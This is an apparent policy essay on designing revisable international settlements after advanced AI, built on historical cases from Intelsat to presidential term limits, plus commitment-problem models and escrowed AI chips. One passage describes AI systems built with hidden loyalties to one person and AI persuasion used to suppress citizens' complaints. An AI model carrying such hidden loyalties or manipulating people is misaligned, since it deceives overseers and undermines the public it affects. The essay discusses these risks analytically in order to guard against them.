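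The Europeans accepted American control largely because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger bargaining position in a second negotiation. The American negotiators knew they would have to make promises about the future in exchange for early control, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They cared most about the first decisions, particularly the choice of satellite. The telephone company AT&T favoured satellites in lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and suited busy routes between rich countries. The government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because they work with simpler ground stations that poorer countries could afford. The United States got the satellites it wanted, and in return it accepted less influence later.

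The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set out when and how the parties would renegotiate. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on possible permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The target for the new terms to take effect was 1 January 1970. Those terms had to protect existing investments, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, and give every participant a chance to help set general policy. A country could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including a share of future costs under contracts already signed.

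But the interim terms would continue until permanent ones replaced them, so the United States would keep its majority for as long as the talks lasted. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, told Seavey (1985), in *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, that his predecessor but one had expected to finish in a single meeting. The talks took 27 months. COMSAT (1969) pointed out in a draft paper that the 1964 agreement did not specify when the permanent terms would count as being in force, or what would happen to the rights of members that did not want to continue. By then the organisation had 69 members, compared with 11 when it began, and most of them wanted it to stop being an American project.

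The delegates argued for weeks at a time about COMSAT's role and whether groups of countries could launch their own satellites. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises, and the conference settled the last points in May 1971. The INTELSAT agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years after the target date.

The new terms greatly reduced American control. Under the permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), no member of the board of governors may cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors share any excess equally. A substantive decision needs either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their votes. At the 40% cap, the United States could still block the first route on its own, but it needed the support of three other governors to pass a decision by that route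 or to block the second. COMSAT kept most of its management role for six more years, under contract, before an international staff took over. The Americans had wanted a single global system, but they conceded that regional ones could exist too. Intelsat would assess whether these harmed it, but its findings would not be binding.

So a leading power accepted temporary control, kept a promise to renegotiate, and gave up its majority even though it would have gained from further delay. The United States did this without being forced, because it still needed other countries to host ground stations and to vote for it when governments allocated radio frequencies, and it wanted a success that would embarrass the Soviet Union. Its share of traffic was also going to fall. Washburn recalled that COMSAT's managers knew this when they agreed to the cap, although the company's chairman seemed to take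 the outcome as a personal defeat.

A leader in AI might have none of these reasons. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance to grow. For now, the United States depends on allies for AI even more than it did for satellites, because Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that produce them. This gives those allies a strong position in a first negotiation, but they could lose that advantage before the second if the United States built its own chip industry.

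It is also unclear how well the example applies to adversaries. Carter's position paper expressed the hope that the Soviet Union would join Intelsat, but the Soviet Union instead launched a small competing organisation in 1971. Intelsat shows that temporary terms can win over allies that already want to cooperate. The governments that most need a reversibility guarantee may distrust the leader too much to accept such terms.

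### How sunset clauses fail

Many temporary laws become permanent. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and attached an expiry date to 16 of its surveillance powers. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. It extended those two several more times before they lapsed in 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept it going in successive versions until permanent legislation replaced it a quarter of a century later.

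Evidence beyond such cases is patchy. Richard Kearney surveyed American state governments in 1990 and found that 36 states had passed laws that would close public agencies unless the legislature renewed them, but about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended the laws. Reviewing the agencies took a great deal of time and money. Some sunset clauses do end laws. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not vote to renew it, and gun owners and manufacturers had organised for years to prevent its renewal.

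Security agencies wanted to keep the surveillance powers and had more influence than the people under surveillance, whereas opponents of the weapons ban were powerful enough to stop its renewal. Whether a law is renewed seems to depend heavily on who has power when it expires. This is discouraging for a rival that will probably be weaker at each renewal than at the last. Requiring the rival's consent helps, but the leader may be able to buy that consent or obtain it through threats.

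The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how states can give up a renewal date by consent. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Most members had promised never to build nuclear weapons, while five could keep theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament. In 1995 the members without weapons could have insisted on another fixed term, which would have set a date for demanding progress, but they agreed to an indefinite extension in return for a stronger review process and a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests. Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Review conferences still take place every five years, but the nuclear powers no longer risk losing the treaty if a conference fails.

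The decision may still have been right, since a treaty that might lapse every few years would have encouraged more countries to keep a weapons programme in reserve. But the states without weapons gave up most of their leverage for promises they could not enforce. A rival should be wary of a similar exchange with an AI leader, and the parties could rule it out by barring removal of the sunset clause for, say, the first three renewals.

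### Getting ahead before the deadline

A leader can leave the deadline in place if it can make the outcome certain beforehand. Suppose it has three times the rival's computing power when they sign, and doubles its own every year while the rival doubles every two years. The ratio is about 4 to 1 after one year and 17 to 1 after five. The rival still has its vote at the renewal conference, but it has very little to threaten or offer. The arrangement may then reach lock-in escape velocity while it is still officially temporary.

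American industrial strength at Intelsat already exceeded American formal control. In 1972, the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending. The members had agreed to buy the best equipment at the best price and to share out contracts only when bids were comparable, and American firms were usually ahead. The new voting rules could not quickly change that.

The parties can reduce this danger by starting talks on the permanent terms within months of signature, while each side still needs the other. The interim agreement could also settle the main points of the permanent one, as the 1964 agreement did when it guaranteed every participant a say. A rival would want more than a say, such as a minimum share of computing power or a veto over particular decisions. The leader could refuse to let early talks reopen everything it had just agreed to. A possible compromise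 is to fix the rival's minimum position at signature and leave anything above it to the later talks.

### When a deadline restarts the contest

Some agreements end on schedule, and the competition they suspended resumes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of the main naval powers, allowing Japan three tons for every five that Britain and the United States each had. The treaty would last at least until the end of 1936, and any member could end it for everyone from then on by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, the heaviest battleship in history.

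Finke counts the treaty as a relative success, even though several members broke it in spirit or outright. It held back an expensive race for more than a decade. A permanent treaty might not have done better, because Japan would probably have violated it eventually. But Japan's planners knew from the exit date when they could start building openly, and Japanese designers were at work before the limits ended. An AI developer could do the same far more quickly by training a large model on the first day the law allowed it.

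A deadline can also be dangerous before it arrives. If the rival expects to do badly at the renewal conference, it may prefer to sabotage the leader's data centres while it still can. The leader may expect this and take precautions that look like preparations for an attack. A rule that keeps inspections and limits on dangerous systems in place during the talks would calm both sides. The parties could also reduce the leader's privileges over the same period, so that it does not gain from prolonging the talks.

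Frequent deadlines keep an agreement up to date, but they also create more occasions for a breakdown. Suppose each renewal has a 10% chance of ending in a serious confrontation. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one confrontation is 19% for a treaty renewed every ten years, 34% for one renewed every five years, and 88% for one renewed annually. The risk at each annual renewal would probably be lower, because each side would give up less by agreeing to one more year. If it fell to 1%, the chance over 20 years would be about 18%, roughly the same as for the ten-year treaty.

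The parties could lower the stakes by staggering the dates. They could renegotiate voting shares in one year, space claims in the next and the division of profits in the year after that, so that no single conference decides everything. They would lose some chances to trade a concession in one area for a gain in another. But a rival that did badly on voting shares would have less reason to treat that negotiation as its last chance, because another would follow a year later.

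## Protecting dissent and the means to reopen a settlement

Every Soviet constitution from 1924 onwards gave the union's republics the right to leave. None included a procedure for leaving, and people who campaigned for secession risked prison. In April 1990 the Soviet parliament finally passed a secession law, which required a two-thirds vote in a referendum and a transition of up to five years. By the end of 1991 the union had broken up, mainly because the central government had become too weak to hold it together.

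A right to revise a settlement after advanced AI could be useless unless people who want a change can find one another, work out a proposal, get it onto an agenda and come to no harm for trying. Protected dissent means the secured rights and resources that let them do so. A rival government needs territory, revenue and probably armed forces, while a private citizen needs fair courts and a job. Dissenters inside the leading country also help its rivals, because a government that wants to break an agreement abroad may first have to silence people at home who object.

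### Mill's case for critics

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument for protecting critics. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be mistaken, although every age has held beliefs that later ages found false or absurd. He thought people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and that they need discussion to interpret their experience. He concluded that people are justified in acting on a belief only if others are completely free to contradict it. He valued even false objections, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it.

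Mill's argument about opinion within a society also applies well to a settlement. Keeping a choice open has value only if somebody finds out whether the choice was right, and the people it harms are often the first to notice a mistake. Suppose the leader's AI systems divide water between regions and report that shortages have ended, while farmers in one region know their wells are dry. If the farmers cannot publish this, even a well-meaning leader may never learn that the rules need revising.

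Mill did not expect truth to survive without protection. He pointed out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities crushed it each time.

### What dissenters need

Dissenters need to communicate without the leader's permission. If the leader's AI systems run the networks, they could hide a petition from most of the people likely to sign it, and its organisers might never know. Forethought suggests building tools for communication and planning that even a government with advanced AI would find hard to censor.

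Organisers who seek a revision also need protection from surveillance and reprisal. Reprisals can be hard to prove, for example if an organiser loses a loan or a promotion and an automated system generates a plausible reason. Mill thought that shutting people out of work silenced them about as well as prison did. A guarantee could give organisers an income that the leader cannot stop, and require an independent tribunal to review any penalty they suffer within, say, two years of seeking a revision. A rival state needs the same security on a larger scale, because it may hesitate to ask for anything else if it depends on a yearly payment from the leader.

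Good advice may become as important as money, because a leader with superhuman lawyers and negotiators could draft a revision that looked generous but conceded nothing. Forethought proposes giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers, partly to help citizens work out how to keep power widely distributed. The advisers would have to serve the people who consult them, and a rival would want to run its own advisers on hardware that the leader cannot switch off.

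The procedure should make it much easier to bring a revision up for debate than to pass it. For example, a fifth of the votes might be enough to force a formal debate and a written answer within six months, but passing the revision would require the consent of both sides. A limit on how often anyone could raise the same proposal would prevent harassment.

Some designs could add a right to leave. A region that can secede, or a citizen who can emigrate, does not have to persuade the leader. But emigration can weaken the opposition that stays behind. Britain opened a visa route in 2021 for many Hong Kong residents, and well over 100,000 people have used it, including some of the city's most active democrats. Threatening to leave also gives people little leverage if the leader can replace departing workers with AI.

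A missing condition can make the others nearly useless. If free communication, safety from reprisal, secure resources, independent advice and a workable procedure are each independently 80% likely to be available when dissenters need them, all five will be available only 33% of the time. That is barely above the 31% chance of success at which keeping a choice open became worthwhile in the earlier example. If one condition is only 10% likely to hold, the chance falls to 4%. The conditions may instead hold or fail together, in which case the chance could be as high as 80%, but a leader that decided to block revision would then probably attack all of them at once.

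### How AI could remove these supports

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had prepared to use force, but local officials held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated police would not hold back unless someone had designed them to refuse unlawful orders.

East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and still failed to prevent the march. AI would make such surveillance far cheaper, and a government would not need to arrest many people if everyone knew it was listening.

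In an analysis of AI-enabled coups summarised by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways for a few people to take control. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one person instead of an institution, or hide such a loyalty so that nobody detects it. A small group could also keep the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design to itself. Hidden loyalties are especially dangerous for a reversibility guarantee because a rival's inspectors might approve the systems that protect the revision procedure, and discover who controlled them only when the rival tried to use the procedure.

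A leader might also persuade people not to object. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is welcome when the belief is false, but a leader whose AI systems talked to every citizen each day could use similar methods to talk people out of justified complaints.

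Citizens have often won concessions because governments needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Forethought warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour.

### Whether democracy would keep working

Goldstein and Salib think liberal democracies would adapt. They dispute the common comparison with oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on their taxes. In the research behind that comparison, the income comes from abroad and few people help collect it. A government that taxed AI companies at home would still depend on the owners of the AI systems, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Redistribution could also spread ownership. If a single private company owned all the AI labour, Goldstein and Salib expect voters would find it politically easy to expropriate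 the company and share the proceeds.

They also expect democracy's ability to correct errors to become more valuable, because the future will be harder to predict and a dictator might live for centuries. Voters do not have to know which policy is best to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Rulers may also have more to fear from their citizens than pessimists assume, because new technology could make powerful weapons cheap. AI systems with their own goals might also come into conflict with the rulers.

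The argument is most convincing if many people own AI and elections still decide who governs. Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy might work very differently if the government owned one dominant system. Expropriation would be much harder if the company also supplied the police robots, but the police might also use those robots against owners who threatened to stop production. Even if error correction becomes more valuable, it might not survive, because very long-lived rulers would also have more to gain from abolishing elections.

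A foreign rival is in a weaker position than these citizens because it can't vote in the leader's elections. Its position is closer to that of a region or minority that has accepted a stronger party's promise to hold a later vote or limit its own power.

### Promises that stronger parties kept and broke

The table compares five such promises. Southern Sudan and Abyei come from the same peace agreement.

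| Weaker side | Promise | Means of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Sudan | An independence referendum after six years | Its own army and territory, with foreign monitors | It voted in 2011 and became independent |
| Abyei, a district on Sudan's north–south border | A vote on joining the south | A joint battalion and foreign monitors | No official vote |
| Hong Kong | Autonomy for 50 years from 1997 | Local courts, protest and economic importance | China removed much of the autonomy from 2020 |
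| South Africa's outgoing white government | A final constitution that respected 34 principles | A new court, a blocking minority, and influence in the army, civil service and business | The new constitution met the principles |
| New Caledonia's independence movement | Up to three referendums | French constitutional law, votes in the local congress and the ability to disrupt | Three votes, with a boycott of the last |

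Sudan is the most useful of these cases because the same two parties made several promises at once. In January 2005 the government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM), the main southern rebel group, ended a civil war that had lasted more than two decades. They promised southerners an internationally monitored vote on secession after a six-year interim period, in a text the UN Security Council published as *The Comprehensive Peace Agreement* (2005). Neither side could revoke the agreement alone, and both agreed to spend the six years trying to make unity attractive.

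The SPLM kept its army. The two sides also planned joint units of about 39,000 soldiers, but a clause recorded in the PA-X Peace Agreements Database required these units to split back into the original armies if the south seceded. The southern army was slow to give up its positions. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Sudan Comprehensive Peace Agreement*, a record of how the parties carried out the deal, quotes the UN force commander as saying in 2008 that 97.2% of the government's troops had moved north, while only 11.3% of the southern troops stationed north of the line had withdrawn.

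The SPLM could also disrupt the government in Khartoum. According to *Sudan's Comprehensive Peace Agreement*, a briefing on the crisis, the SPLM suspended its participation in the unity government in October 2007 because the ruling party was not carrying out key provisions. It returned in December after the two sides agreed on measures to carry them out. In the January 2011 referendum, almost 99% of voters chose independence, and South Sudan became a state that July.

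Abyei was supposed to vote on the same day, and the agreement specified the two options on the ballot. But it left a commission appointed by the national presidency to decide who counted as a resident, and the parties could not agree on whether nomadic herders from the north should vote. Northern troops moved into Abyei in May 2011, and the area has still not held an official vote.

The agreement offered still less to Southern Kordofan and Blue Nile, two northern states where many people had fought alongside the southerners. Their elected legislatures could review the agreement and ask the national government to negotiate over any shortcomings, a process called "popular consultation." IKV Pax Christi's *The Nuba Mountains* described this process as ill-defined and contrasted it with the south's right to decide its own future. War broke out in both states later in 2011. The Peace Accords Matrix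 scores implementation of the whole agreement at about 73 out of 100 after seven years, but this average doesn't show how unequally the parties fared.

Hong Kong had a clearer promise than any of these northern areas. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised to let the city keep its own courts, freedoms and economic system for 50 years after the handover in 1997. But the treaty gave Britain no tribunal to appeal to, and China's legislature kept the power to interpret and amend Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law. The city's best protection was probably its economic importance, which declined as its economy went from about 18% of the size of mainland China's in 1997 to less than 3% by 2020.

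Mass protests in Hong Kong stopped a security bill in 2003 and an extradition bill in 2019. In June 2020 Beijing bypassed the city's legislature and imposed a national security law. The following year it cut the directly elected seats from half of the legislature to 20 of its 90 seats.

Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, still contained a way to force out the chief executive, who had to resign if two successive legislatures refused to pass the budget. In July 2020 democrats held an unofficial primary to choose candidates who could win a majority and use this power. The authorities charged 47 people with conspiracy to commit subversion over this plan, and a court later sentenced 45 of them to prison for up to ten years.

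In South Africa, the side that made the promise was about to become the stronger one. The white government negotiated the interim constitution of 1993 knowing that the African National Congress (ANC) would almost certainly win the first election open to all adults. An elected assembly would write the final constitution within two years. The text had to follow 34 agreed principles, win a two-thirds majority, and be certified by a new Constitutional Court. The ANC won about 63% of the vote in 1994, just short of the two-thirds it needed to write the text alone. In September 1996 the court rejected the first version, partly because it gave the provinces too little power. The assembly revised it, and the court approved the new text in December.

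The court could not have forced the ANC to obey. But the ANC needed soldiers, officials and businesses that had worked under the old government, and many of its own leaders wanted a constitution that courts could enforce. A vaguer principle on self-determination, which the negotiators added early in 1994, achieved much less. It helped bring Afrikaner nationalists into the election, but the homeland they wanted was never created.

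After deadly violence over independence in the 1980s, France agreed in the Nouméa Accord of 1998 to transfer powers to New Caledonia, its territory in the Pacific, and to allow up to three referendums on independence. France wrote the arrangement into its constitution. A third of the local congress could call the second and third votes, so supporters of independence did not need a majority to get them. The accord also restricted the vote to long-term residents, so that newcomers from France could not decide the result.

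Independence won 43% in 2018 and 47% in 2020. France scheduled the third vote for December 2021, and independence leaders asked for a delay because many families were mourning deaths from Covid-19. When France refused, the leaders organised a boycott, and turnout fell from 86% to 44%. Almost everyone who voted chose to stay with France. France had held all the votes it promised, but because it insisted on the date, its opponents would not accept the result. A guarantee should therefore specify how the parties choose the date of a vote, and what happens if one side has a serious reason to postpone it.

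New Caledonia's independence movement could still make changing the rules dangerous. In 2024 a French bill to let newer residents vote in provincial elections there set off riots in which 14 people died, and France dropped the bill.

### Presidents who tried to stay in office

Term limits provide a much larger set of cases. A president who accepts a term limit promises to give up power so that others can compete for it, and may have to keep that promise while still commanding the police and the army. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 presidents in 106 countries whose last permitted term expired in or after 2000, and found 60 attempts to evade the limits, about two-thirds of them successful.

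None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Forty tried to amend it. Five mainly relied on writing a new constitution and claiming their earlier terms no longer counted, which worked every time. A reversibility guarantee would need protection against the same tactic, since a leader could replace the whole settlement and claim that the old right to revise it had lapsed.

Fifteen of the amendment attempts failed, 12 of them because of popular resistance. Only one court, Colombia's constitutional court, halted an attempt, while courts helped the president in about 30% of the successful ones. A demanding amendment rule did not protect Rwanda's term limit either. President Paul Kagame's supporters needed three-quarters of each chamber of parliament and a majority in a referendum, and they got both, with 98.9% of the referendum vote.

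These figures do not show how often a term limit will hold. Versteeg and colleagues point out that presidents who lack the power to change the constitution are unlikely to try, so the 60 attempts come largely from presidents who expected to succeed. Some presidents who left on time may have done so because they expected protests or could not get the votes for an amendment. The count of failed attempts could therefore understate how effective both resistance and strict rules are.

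An attempt to scrap a term limit is public and easy to understand, so it gives scattered opponents a reason to act together. A reversibility guarantee should make breaches equally easy to recognise, for example by setting a date by which a vote must take place. Presidents also misjudge their support, because people who fear the government hide their real opinions until they see others protesting. But a ruler with advanced AI might be much harder to surprise. If the AI could estimate every citizen's real opinion, the ruler would know how large a protest was likely to be and whom to arrest beforehand.

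*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey term limits that let them run again after a break. This resembles Przeworski's explanation of why election losers comply. It suggests that an AI leader might accept an unwelcome revision more readily if it could later ask for a reversal.

### Whether power or wording explains the results

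Retained power seems to explain these outcomes better than wording does. Hong Kong had a detailed treaty but little leverage once its economy mattered less to China. Abyei was promised a ballot with two specified options but did not get it, while southern Sudan had an army and got its vote. The comparison within Sudan is especially helpful because both votes had the same agreement, government and date. It does not isolate the effect of power, though, because the south also had the clearest promise, and its strength is probably why it got that promise.

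Wording can matter too. In South Africa, the court compared the draft with the agreed principles, and the assembly had to change particular provisions. Iceland is harder to explain by power. Its 1918 treaty with Denmark let either side demand a revision after 1940, and end the union if they had not agreed on a new treaty within three years. Iceland had no army, yet it left in 1944. Denmark was under German occupation and could do little to stop it, but it accepted the result after the war. A stronger party may keep its word to a weaker one if it does not greatly mind losing.

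A handful of cases can show that clear wording does not guarantee a promise will be kept, and that a weaker side sometimes gets what the stronger one promised. How often either happens remains unknown, because anyone who knows the outcomes can pick cases to suit a theory. A better test would collect every such promise from a given period, measure each side's power at signing, and check whether the promise was kept. The term-limit study comes closer to this because it aims to cover every attempt since 2000. It found that resistance stopped far more presidents than courts did, but it does not directly compare the effects of power and wording.

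An AI rival could draw false comfort from the Sudanese case. Southern Sudan's army was still a serious threat six years after the agreement because neither side's weapons had changed much. If the leader's technology makes the rival's forces obsolete within two years, the rival's position will be more like Hong Kong's by the time its vote is due. The rival would need a form of power that keeps its value as the leader advances.

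### Movements that would use revision to end revision

Some dissenters would use their protection to abolish everyone else's. In March 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority the constitution required, to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The government had already arrested many Communist deputies, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote.

Mill thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. The same reasoning supports preventing anyone, including dissenters, from abolishing the right to revise, because a vote to end all later votes would bind people who changed their minds and people not yet born.

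This rule limits what a movement can enact, but the parties to the settlement must also decide whether the movement may organise. Germany's postwar constitution allows the Constitutional Court to ban political parties that try to destroy the democratic order. In 2017 the court found that the far-right National Democratic Party had this aim, but refused to ban it because it was too weak to have a realistic chance of succeeding.

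Acting too early can be disastrous. In January 1992 the Algerian army cancelled an election that the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win. Supporters argued that the Front would never allow another election, but nobody can know what it would have done in office. The civil war that followed killed tens of thousands of people, and many estimates exceed 100,000.

An AI leader would have a motive to accuse every serious opponent of planning to end revision. A guarantee should therefore leave people free to argue for permanence, and restrict a group only if it takes concrete steps to end revision, such as trying to seize the AI systems that protect the next vote. Both sides should have to agree to any restriction, and it should expire after a fixed time. If large majorities on both sides still wanted to close a question forever, they could vote on it twice, ten years apart, with every protection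 for dissent in force between the votes.

The rival may object most to these protections. The Chinese Communist Party does not tolerate organised opposition, and it would probably see a promise to protect critics inside China as foreign interference. The parties could instead protect only objections to the settlement itself, and let each government handle its other critics as it does now. Beijing would find this easier to sign, but it could then punish a Chinese citizen harmed by the settlement for criticising the Party in their complaint. Both governments would also lose some of the warnings that Mill thought they needed.

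## Making the promise costly to break

The leader has to honour a reversibility guarantee when its own power is greatest. The rival accepts the settlement while it can still sabotage data centres or threaten a war. It asks for a revision years later, when the leader's AI systems may have neutralised those threats and the leader has little to gain by keeping its word. Designers can attach a penalty to breaking the promise, but it must still hurt a leader that has become far richer and better armed.

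### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained how it can cause a war. In his model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. War is wasteful, so some peaceful division would always suit both states better. But the rising state cannot bind itself to that division. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the other state would concede to avoid a war. The declining state foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

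The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, which is close to the fear that a reversibility guarantee is meant to reduce. Neither state has misjudged the other or wants to conquer it, and the declining state does not fear a later invasion. Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans, but everyone could see that nobody could enforce such a promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he does not consider it the only cause.

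Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what is in dispute, each side now has an even chance of winning, and both care about the future almost as much as the present. By fighting now, the rival can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the original value.

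| Rival's chance of winning later | What the leader could then expect from war | Most it would leave the rival in peace | Rival's best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56 | 44 | Wait |
| 25% | 60 | 40 | Either |
| 20% | 64 | 36 | Fight |

In the last row, a guarantee that promised the rival 45 would require the leader to accept 55 when it could expect 64 from a war. The rival has no reason to believe this promise unless the leader would lose at least 9 by breaking it. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might win with almost no destruction, which would make the gap far larger. The same total shift in power is less dangerous if it is spread over many periods. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war before one state develops it.

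Patell and Guest call the AI version the "power shift" problem. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial after AI has multiplied the leader's wealth. This adds to the type shift problem described earlier, in which the leader's aims change.

### Why a promise of revision is harder to enforce

Patell and Guest write about promises not to destroy other states. A promise to allow revision has to hold for longer, because it matters most to a rival that never catches up. If the leader has a 3% chance each year of deciding to break its word, the cumulative chance is 26% over ten years and 78% over fifty.

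A leader can also break the promise gradually and deniably, blocking a revision by questioning who may vote, asking for another study, or postponing a conference because of an emergency. Such moves are harder to notice than an invasion. The people of Abyei lost their vote in a dispute over who counted as a resident, though no one cancelled it outright.

Refusing a single revision will usually gain the leader less than destroying a rival would, so a smaller penalty may be enough to deter it. But if the leader can refuse every revision for a century, it may gain almost as much as it would from conquest.

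### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest use a scheme from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) to sort the possible costs by when a government incurs them and whether the amount depends on what it does later. In the table, *m* is the size of the cost and *V_D* is what an aggressive leader would gain by exploiting its dominance. The payoffs assume that the rival has not attacked.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Payoff if it keeps its word | Payoff if it breaks its word |
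|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 0 | *V_D* − *m* |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | −*m* | *V_D* − *m* |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | −*m* | *V_D* − *m* |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | 0 | *V_D* − *m* |

A public promise ties a government's hands if breaking it would bring disgrace or sanctions. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but reduces a country's losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to peaceful promises, with a deposit that the leader recovers by behaving well.

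Sunk and instalment costs cannot separate an honest leader from a patient aggressor. Suppose a leader of either type would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressor would later gain 50 by exploiting its dominance. An honest leader would accept costs of up to 20 to prevent the war. An aggressor would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain the 50. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressor would therefore also deter the honest leader.

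These costs also don't restrain the aggressor afterwards. It has paid, or will have to pay, the same amount whether or not it keeps its word, so breaking it still leaves the aggressor 50 better off. The instalments would be an even weaker signal if the aggressor could stop paying them once it was dominant. A leader that spent a fortune on foreign aid to prove its goodwill might therefore impress its rival without protecting it.

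In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made signals more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. This is encouraging for deposits. But the experiments measured whether people found a signal credible, and a government facing permanent domination should also ask what the leader will want to do later.

### How large the penalty must be

In the table, a leader that has become dominant gets 0 by keeping its word and *V_D* − *m* by breaking it, if the penalty is of the tying-hands or reducible kind. Such a penalty therefore deters the leader from breaking its word if *m* is at least *V_D*.

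Suppose the penalty is 60 and the gain from breaking the promise is 50. An aggressive leader would lose 10 by breaking it, so it complies. AI then raises the gain to 500. The leader would now be 440 better off breaking the promise, so the guarantee fails even though the agreement has not changed. A penalty that had also grown tenfold, to 600, would still deter it. The parties should therefore define the penalty as a share of something that grows with the leader's power, such as its computing capacity, instead of as a fixed sum.

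The leader must also believe the penalty is likely to be enforced. A penalty of 60 deters a breach worth 50 only if the leader thinks the chance of enforcement is at least 83%. Gradual breaches are harder to deter, because a leader could gain the same 50 in ten steps worth 5 each, none serious enough to trigger the full penalty. A penalty of 6 for each step would deter them, but only if inspectors caught and proved at least five steps in six.

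A large enough penalty makes honest and aggressive leaders behave alike, so the rival does not need to know which kind it faces. In the earlier game, such a penalty would make the rival more confident that even an aggressive leader's domination could be reversed.

A leader's willingness to accept the penalty usually reveals little about its intentions, since an aggressor would also accept it if the alternative were war. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressor is so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. With the figures above, such an aggressor would refuse any penalty of 70 or more, which an honest leader would accept.

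### Holding the leader's assets in escrow

In escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if its owner meets agreed conditions. A leader could deposit money, equipment or computing hardware, and would forfeit it by blocking a revision. Unlike disgrace, this loss would not depend on how much anyone still cared about the leader's promises.

If the deposit is returned after ten years, an aggressor can keep its promise until then and break it the next day. Returning a tenth after each successful review conference only postpones the problem, because little of the deposit is left by the last conference. One solution is to hold the deposit until well after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI. This would give the rival a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up, but a right of revision has to last longer than any such period.

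Patell and Guest suggest computing hardware because the leader could leave it in escrow indefinitely and still use it. The leader would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and run its models on them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement suits a reversibility guarantee fairly well. The chips would also become more valuable as AI did, although newer chips would eventually make them obsolete.

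The deposit would need regular adjustment. Suppose a leader keeps 30% of its chips abroad and then doubles its capacity at home every year without adding to the deposit. After three years the share abroad is about 5%, and the leader could lose it without much trouble. Requiring a fixed share would solve this, but the leader would have to let inspectors count its chips at home and accept a deposit large enough to outweigh everything it could gain by breaking its word. Few governments would accept such a deposit voluntarily.

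A dominant leader might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of a breach, so that the leader would have to strike the host and the rival simultaneously. Dividing the chips among several countries would make such an attack harder. But an obstructed conference is a less obvious breach than an attack, and a host that destroyed very expensive hardware over a procedural dispute would be taking a great risk. A host might also be too friendly with the leader to act, or act on a pretext because it favoured the rival. The agreement should specify which tribunal decides whether a breach has occurred and how quickly it must rule.

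### Automatic penalties and the Iran snapback

A penalty is more credible if it doesn't depend on someone being willing to impose it. Patell and Guest discuss "automatic degradation", in which evidence of an attack by the leader would disable some of the leader's own assets. For example, a switch could cut the power to its military data centres. They cite a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

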